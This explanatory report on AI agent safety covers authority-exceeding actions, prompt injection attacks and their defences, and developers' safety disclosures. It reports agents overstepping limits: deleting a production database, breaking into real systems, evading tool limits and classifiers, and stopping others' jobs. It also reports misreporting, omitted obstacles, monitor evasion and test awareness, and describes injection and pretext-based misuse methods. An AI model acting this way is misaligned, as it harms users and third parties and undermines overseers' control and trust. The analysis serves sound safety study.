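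An agent may understand its goal and still exceed its authority to reach it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases from testing and internal use. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it withheld the organisations' names and many details to protect them, so outsiders largely have to trust that judgment.

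Side effects are hard to forbid because no user can list everything she wants the agent to leave alone. The agent may even have permission to take the action that causes them.

Inaccurate reports make the other three failures harder to detect, since the user often relies on the agent's account of what it did. An agent might give an inaccurate report without intending to deceive, for example because it assumed that a command worked. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the September model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to, if the harm seemed low.

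Harm can also come from attackers who plant instructions for an agent to find, but in the incidents below nobody was attacking the agent.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The agent deleted his production database, which held live data, during what he called a code freeze.

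The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, because it had destroyed every version. But Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) also reported that he got the data back, but described the recovery as manual. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

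Lemkin gave his instruction in a conversation, and no technical barrier kept the agent from the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most because it works even if the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

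The agent's false report could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. The deletion was reversible, but a user who trusted the report might have given up on the data or overwritten it.

### The wrong jobs stopped

A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that was running on a shared server and no longer producing useful results. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (April 2026) calls this behaviour reckless. It uses the word for ignoring obvious or stated safety limits, without implying anything about the model's reasoning.

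The researcher had authorised the model to stop a job, but it chose a method that stopped many, so the damage was mostly a side effect. The missing safeguard was probably a limit on access, since a credential that could stop only the researcher's own job would have protected the others. People can rerun such jobs, but they have to pay for the computing twice.

### Security tests that reached real systems

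The most serious incidents of 2026 came from tests of hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of data, the "flag", in a simulated network and ask the model to retrieve it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during such exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

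One of the affected systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs software packages to scan them for malware. Claude's code ran there, copied credentials and reached further systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Another model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped the attack after recognising that the cloud account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise.

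The test network was not actually closed. Anthropic had also run the models without the classifiers and monitoring it adds to its released products, although the models did have their normal safety training. The company notified everyone affected. Nobody can undo the intrusion, though owners can cancel their stolen credentials.

Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but that search overlooked some tests with internet access. After a fourth incident turned up in August, the company searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. The wider search is fairly good evidence that such break-ins were rare, though the gaps in the first search show that a developer can easily miss them.

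Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up rather than the model in a letter to Congress and later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company could have handled the matter better.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute makes it hard to blame the set-up alone. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Across its tests, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public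 software project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access as standard, which makes a repeat less likely.

During testing, OpenAI's agents breached some of the company's internal systems and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it tightened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer.

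The models in these tests were told to hack, with some safeguards off, so the 21% figure doesn't show how often an office agent breaks into something. According to Axios, both companies' incidents suggested that the models were trying to finish their assigned tests, not pursuing goals of their own. That is somewhat reassuring, but it makes little difference to a company whose systems they entered.

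### Tests of unauthorised behaviour

Developers now try to measure such behaviour before release. In one of Anthropic's tests, the sandbox is deliberately weakened so that the model can use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports these figures.

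The fall from 39% is large, while the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means little. None of these figures is a rate for everyday use. Most real tasks offer no such temptation, which would make violations rarer, but a long task may offer several. Real sandboxes can also be weak by accident. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in one to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low-severity.

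OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks and reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer or user wants.

Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did badly enough that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited a high level of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Greater independence makes such faults dangerous because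 fewer people are watching what the model does.

The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercially valuable release. It is weaker evidence that they catch every model that should be stopped, because models that wrongly pass don't get reported.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. For example, an agent asked to add up sales from twelve monthly files might find one missing, add up the other eleven, and present the total without comment. It would have broken no rule about access and its arithmetic would be correct, but the user would have a wrong annual figure and no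 reason to doubt it.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, but the instructions don't necessarily help someone who uses the same model through another company's product. A scaffold that lists failed tool calls next to the agent's answer would let users see the failures without relying on the model to report them.

### When a model suspects a test

All these results apply to real use only if models behave the same way there as in tests. Models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that behaves better when it suspects one will look safer than it is.

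Anthropic examined whether Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested was connected to its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from a set of simulated situations, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

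If Mythos 5.2 had recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, every violation would have come from the other 57%. The violation rate in those scenarios would then be roughly 5.4% (3.1% ÷ 0.57), which is higher than the overall 3.1% but still far below 39%.

The uncertainty grows quickly as models recognize tests more often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If only 4% of the sandbox scenarios had seemed real, a 3.1% result could mean violations in up to 78% of those. This isn't an estimate, because the 43% and the 96% come from other tests, and a model that wonders whether it is being tested may still behave normally. But it shows that a good score proves little if the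 model suspects that nearly every scenario is a test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks a situation is fake may take a harmful action because it expects nobody to get hurt, and its test results would then exaggerate the danger. The same belief is dangerous when the situation is real. In Anthropic's four hacking incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation, but the systems they broke into were real.

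cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. The complaint seems right, because readers can't tell from the 43% alone whether to adjust the other results up or down. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If developers could show that a model does this, its awareness of tests would hardly matter.

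The problem extends beyond Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages from OpenAI's system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Records of real work partly avoid the problem because the model has less reason to suspect a test, but they show only what the monitors detect.

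### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic combines such evidence in a risk report every three to six months. In the August 2026 edition, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

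In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company left out of the public version.

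The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The veto gave the reviewers some reason to be gentle, which makes their sharp criticism more credible.

Anthropic and METR agree on the level of risk but not on how well Anthropic has shown it. How long their conclusion holds depends partly on the reasons for it. Safeguards can protect people from a more capable model, at least for a while, but a model's limited ability no longer protects them once newer models can do more. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the July verdict doesn't automatically cover either. Anthropic again rated the risk "low" for Mythos 5.2.

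METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk that AI could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

"Low" refers to catastrophes in these reviews. A model could delete a customer's database every week without changing the verdict.

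### The case that most agent actions are safe

Agents mostly do routine work, such as reading files, running searches and editing documents that someone can restore. Only 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's February sample appeared irreversible. The worst break-ins happened in tests where agents were told to hack and some protections were switched off. The Replit deletion happened in ordinary use, but Lemkin got his data back.

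Anthropic found similar behaviour when it monitored real work inside the company. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, occasionally by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started subagents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses). They served the user's task, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions.

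This is a strong argument against treating every tool call as dangerous or asking people to approve each one. It is less persuasive as an argument that agents need little supervision, because we can learn little about the rare harmful action from the average one. An agent that reads a thousand files and then deletes the wrong database does serious damage, even though nearly all its actions are harmless.

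The 0.01% rate is also higher when counted per job instead of per completion, because one job can take many completions. If each job took 100 completions and the cases were spread evenly, a rate just under 0.01% would mean such behaviour in nearly one job in a hundred. Fewer jobs would be affected if several cases tended to occur in the same job. Any cases that the monitors missed would raise the figure.

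## How can attackers turn agents to their own ends?

An attacker can hijack someone else's agent by planting instructions in material it will read, or use their own agent to break into other people's systems. The first method, prompt injection, works because a language model receives its user's request and everything it reads as one stream of text. By September 2026 the most resistant models resisted nearly all known attacks in tests, but a stronger automated attacker still often succeeded. It is therefore safer to assume that some hijackings will succeed and to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

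### How a document becomes an instruction

Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in her CV that tells the model to recommend her for an interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model reads it and may follow it. This example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

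The software joins the recruiter's instructions and the CV into a single sequence of tokens, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict what should come next. Developers can mark where the CV begins and train the model to treat what follows as information, not as instructions. The model usually does so, but neither the marker nor the training guarantees it.

Older software had a similar flaw called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reached a database and ran as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

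Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its own rules. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

The rigged CV can win one candidate an undeserved interview. An agent with more access can do more harm. Suppose the traveller's agent reads planted text on the hotel's website. If the agent can only read web pages, the worst result is a misleading answer. If it can also read her inbox and send email, the text could make it forward her private messages to a stranger.

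Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named this combination. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of these abilities:

- it can read private data
- it takes in content that an attacker could have written
- it can send information out

Each of these three abilities is ordinary, and a useful assistant may need them all. The third, sending information out, is easy to overlook because any request to a website, even one to load an image, can carry information to whoever runs the site. MCP makes it easy to combine tools that are harmless separately. GitHub's own MCP server had all three abilities. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private projects, and publish changes.

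Willison's test covers only data theft, so an agent can pass it and still be dangerous. An agent that can't send data out could still delete files if it followed instructions planted by an attacker.

### Comparing the defences

*Training* teaches the model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. It requires no effort from the user, and the gains can be large. When Anthropic tested browser agents with other safeguards off for its July 2026 system card, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5. But training doesn't guarantee protection against attacks unlike those the model was trained on.

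*Filters* check material before the model acts on it, or check the action the model proposes. Some work much better than others. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, with 100 attempts per environment, the company's old safeguards cut attackers' success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones cut it to 1.4%. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

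*Separation* keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published an influential design of this kind in 2025. For the flight change, it might work like this:

1. One model sees only the traveller's request and plans the steps.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the airline's page and returns only what the plan asks for, such as a departure time and a fee.
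3. Ordinary software carries those values to the next step, and checks where they came from before it lets them into a payment or an email.

Planted text could make the second model return the wrong fee, but it couldn't add a step that emails a stranger. The drawback is that strict separation restricts an agent's ability to change its plan based on what it reads. The agent that filed business receipts was useful because it did this after reading the expense policy.

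Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from a successful attack. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads a text, its privileges should drop to those of the text's author. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools its user would give that stranger. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests. This makes it harder for an attacker to collect stolen data, but doesn't stop planted text from misleading the model. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was "not meant for everyone", because it removes some useful functions.

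Such limits work only if they have no gaps, and Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects many cases where they had one. Claude Cowork could contact only sites on an approved list, but the list included Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker could also have an account. In July 2026 Ayush Paul found a gap in the rules on which links Claude's chat product could open, and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed that gap by stopping Claude from following links found in pages it had fetched.

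*Confirmation* requires a person to approve potentially harmful actions before the agent takes them. It fails if the person approves without reading, as people usually did in Anthropic's coding study, or if the developer misjudges which actions need approval. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without asking, and researchers showed that opening such a message could leak links to the user's files.

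Training and filters make a hijacking less likely, and permissions limit the damage if one succeeds. The traveller's agent, for example, would benefit from a model that resists planted text and an email tool that can write only to the hotel.

### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker made and how they prepared. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of the attempts worked.

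If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries. The success rate was only 78.6% after 200 tries, which means that attacks failed every time in some situations but worked quickly in others, and a real attacker needs to find only one situation where they work.

The most detailed recent results come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card and cover Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but has stricter safeguards.

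| Test | Attempts allowed | How the attacker prepared | Success without injection filters | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks from public competitions, 37 scenarios | 1 or 15 | Fixed attacks that had worked on several other models | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
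| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Trained for longer, on more varied attacks and the same scenarios | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Controlling a screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Optimised against the same scenarios | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 and reused | 2.64% of attempts | 0%, in auto mode |

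The 1.0% and 56.87% figures are for the same product in the same month, but they differ because the tests used different attackers, settings and ways of counting. Even with filters, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair point about an attacker who sends one email to a stranger's agent, but it is less reassuring for a popular coding agent, because an attacker can get the same product and practise on it privately.

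All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the stronger coding test happened when an older model, Opus 4.8, was answering in its place. The product switches to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags a request as dangerous hacking, which happened for about 64% of requests in the test. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although the classifier may have diverted the strongest attacks. The safeguard against dangerous hacking requests therefore made the product more vulnerable to the attacks in this test. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

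A good score can go out of date quickly. In July, the older coding attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. In September, the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without injection filters, and Anthropic confirmed that some of those attacks beat Opus 5 itself, not just its fallback. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, did about as well or better on every injection test Anthropic reported later that month, though the company noted that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

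### Comparing developers

The competition attacks are the best basis for comparing companies. They come from a public contest, run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which people tried to hijack agents through the material the agents read (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes helped write the paper.

In the September edition of the resulting benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Their success rate against most others was between 24% and 53%. In the July edition, it was 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Opus 5.

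Opus 5 scored 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The test conditions also changed slightly, but the newer attacks probably explain much of the rise. The gap between Claude and its rivals is large enough to remain despite such changes. Still, Anthropic chose to publish these comparisons, and the companies' products may have had different safeguards switched on.

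Other developers publish less for outsiders to examine. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 was unusual in breaking results down by setting. The breakdown is useful because someone choosing a browser agent learns little from results for coding.

### Solved, or only contained?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts Anthropic's July result, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, with OpenAI's December 2025 statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C shares OpenAI's view. He calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

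The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (reposted by Willison, 2025).

Some Anthropic staff have since sounded much more confident. Boris Cherny, in a July comment quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". Cat Wu said Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The company also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

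By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in 72 scenarios could still mean a true failure rate of up to about one in 24, even if the scenarios are typical of real attacks. A few weeks after the company announced the Trajectory Labs result, it reported in its September card that the stronger coding attacker could get past its injection filters. The results don't contradict each other, because the September test didn't include auto mode's second filter, which checks outgoing actions, but they make it hard to call the problem solved.

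Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve everything, but wants more independent evidence. He doubts any filter could catch a software package whose normal-looking set-up instructions install a second, malicious package. Developers install unfamiliar packages all the time, so neither the planted text nor the action has to look suspicious. He also considers a 99% success rate a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

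Forged emails can fool people too, and companies still give employees access to private data, so a very low failure rate might be good enough for many uses. But a message that fools one copy of a model may fool thousands of others with almost no extra effort. Agents have become much harder to hijack, but nobody has shown that a skilled attacker can't do it, so the evidence so far favors limiting what a hijacked agent can do over relying on preventing hijacking. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which caused a decade of breaches after websites adopted databases faster than the fix.

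### When the person in control is the attacker

None of these defences helps when the agent's own user wants to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected that September. Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them.

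According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. The attackers chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. They had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and had divided the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent on their own. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the victims and worked with the authorities.

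Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers questioned how much of this was new. They pointed out that the attackers relied on widely available hacking tools and that few of the attacks succeeded. Critics including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont also objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Without these traces, outsiders also couldn't test the attribution to China.

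Anthropic reported a serious weakness in Claude, the agent involved. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

The 80% to 90% figure is less remarkable than it sounds, because the agent also makes roughly 80% of the execution decisions in ordinary Claude Code sessions. The spies seem to have used it much as programmers do, choosing the goal and delegating the steps. That makes Anthropic's account more believable but weakens the suggestion that the attack was almost independent of people. The lasting advantage for the attackers was probably the labour the agent saved, which let a small team pursue many targets at once.

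Developers train models to refuse malicious requests, with partial success. For its September card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, without the extra safeguards used in its products. The model refused in 90.3% of these attempts and helped with 98.4% of legitimate security tasks. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

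Refusing the right requests is difficult because a company testing its own network and a thief breaking into someone else's may ask for the same thing. The espionage group exploited this by lying about its purpose. Monitoring a whole account can reveal a pattern that no single request would, but it doesn't work when someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

Refusals can also hide what a model can do. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on two simulated campaigns, one to manipulate voters and one to inflame social divisions. This version scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the normally trained model refused both tasks. The targets were simulated people, so the scores show that the model could run the accounts and publish the posts, but not that it would change anyone's mind.

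### The October intrusion at Anthropic

Anthropic itself became a target in October 2026. Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents got into the company's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute that followed.

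Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached its model weights, its source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

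The two companies agree that the break-in happened, but not on how serious or legitimate it was. Each has a reputation to protect, and Cathedral has an interest in showing that its agents are powerful. Because the victim acknowledged the intrusion, this case gives stronger support than the espionage report does to the claim that agents can help attackers enter a well-resourced company. It doesn't show that agents can break in without skilled people, who at least chose the target and built the system.

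### Agents as defenders

The same hacking skills also help people find and repair weaknesses before criminals use them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models that are best at hacking so they can secure their own software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the models have already helped defenders secure critical programs.

Defensive agents are also exposed to prompt injection, because their work requires them to read code that an attacker may have written. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed that planted text could turn an agent against the user who asked it to check third-party code for danger. A defender can reduce that risk by running the agent in a sandbox that contains no passwords and has no access to the company's other systems.

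## What do developers disclose about their agents?

Developers publish far more about what their agents can do than about how safe they are. At the end of 2025, public documents described a sandbox for only nine of 30 leading agents, and defences against planted instructions (prompt injection) for only seven. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more since, but they were already among the most open companies. Laws in the European Union and several American states now require some disclosure, but mostly about models or customer-facing chatbots.

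### How researchers compiled the Index

These figures come from the 2025 AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues used the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find 95 candidate products. They compared the list with the previous Index, a Princeton leaderboard and a directory of more than 600 agents, and asked two experts on China to look for gaps. Thirty agents passed their tests of agency, importance and availability. If a company sold both a ready-made agent and a kit for building similar ones, the researchers usually merged the two and described the most capable version.

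Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in all. The fields cover the product, the company behind it, its technical abilities, its autonomy and controls, its behaviour towards other systems, and its safety and evaluation. Each researcher took particular fields for every agent, so the same person judged all the companies on a given point. At least one other person reviewed each entry, and the team settled discrepancies in only 37.

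The researchers relied on public documents such as manuals, websites, demonstrations and published papers. They opened accounts where they could to see how products worked, but didn't test how any agent behaved. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

### What the Index found

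Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with about 8% of the entries in other fields.

| What public documents showed, 31 December 2025 | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 |
| Results on tests of ability | 9 |
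| A bug bounty or another way to report security flaws | 18 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No default practice of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One passage in the paper gives the number as two, but its findings list all four. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and the agent from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, each had information in only one.

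Many of the 21 agents without a disclosure practice are kits for businesses. Their makers leave it to the business using the kit to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, so people aren't told if the business forgets. An agent without a disclosure practice doesn't necessarily pretend to be human.

The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), similarly reported that developers gave ample information about abilities and uses but little about safety. The two editions used different criteria, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure improved.

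### Chat, browser and workplace agents

The Index sorts agents by how people use them, and autonomy differs a good deal among the three types.

| Type | Agents | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3: the agent does one set of actions, then waits for the user | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5: the agent works through a whole errand | 60% |
| Workplace | 13 | L1 to L2 while someone designs the agent, L3 to L5 once it is running | 66% |

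These ranges are only tendencies. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code both count as chat agents, for example, but can reach L4.

Developers disclose the least about safety for the types of agent that act most independently, which a person is also least likely to be watching. The difference probably comes from who makes the agents rather than from their autonomy. Several chat agents come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which publish long safety reports on their models anyway, while most workplace agents come from business software firms, which tend to treat safety as a matter of data security.

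Documentation for 20 of the 30 agents describes a way to pause or stop the agent. Four agents that can run on their own had no documented stop control: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some workplace platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once.

### Three agents compared

Staufer and colleagues looked more closely at one popular agent of each type.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
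|---|---|---|---|
| Type and autonomy | Chat, L2 to L4 | Browser, L4 to L5 | Workplace, L1 to L3 in design and L5 in use |
| Approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | None described once a task starts | Required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
| Containment | A virtual computer run by OpenAI, with limited network access | None documented | Mostly works within the company's own databases and tools |
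| Published safety tests | Its own system card, covering misuse, false statements, hacking ability and other risks | None for the agent, though Perplexity has published research on prompt injection | A security firm tested it, but HubSpot gives no method or results |

Of the agents compared, ChatGPT Agent has the best disclosure. OpenAI makes the model, the scaffold and the virtual computer, so it can test them together. The agent's weakness is that it does everything from answering questions to placing orders in one chat window, so a user may not realise that a request will trigger real actions.

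Comet has the highest autonomy in the Index, but its developer discloses very little safety information. In 2025, researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet. Breeze has data security and privacy certificates, which show that HubSpot follows certain procedures for handling data, but not how often a Breeze agent changes the wrong record.

### Why a safe model can make an unsafe agent

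Most companies in the Index build on someone else's model, usually a version of GPT, Claude or Gemini, and may cite the model developer's safety tests. Those tests are useful, and people can learn about many products from one good test because so many agents share a few models. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, permissions, memory and the instructions in its scaffold.

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding test but was often hijacked when it controlled a screen without safeguards. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate how easily a screen-controlling agent could be hijacked. Testing only Claude Fable 5.1 would also have missed a weakness that appears when the product switches to an older model.

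The scaffold can also make an agent safer than its model. A model that often tries to delete live data can't do so with read-only credentials. The builder therefore has to test the complete agent, with the tools and permissions that customers will use, and test it again when the model changes.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Suppose a firm uses HubSpot's Breeze to build an agent that updates customer records when a sale closes, and the agent overwrites the wrong ones. Perhaps OpenAI's model misread a record, HubSpot's template was unclear, the firm turned off approvals, or an employee typed an ambiguous note. All four may have contributed, and each party sees only part of what happened.

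| Party | What it controls | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in refusals | The firm's data, and the purpose of the agent |
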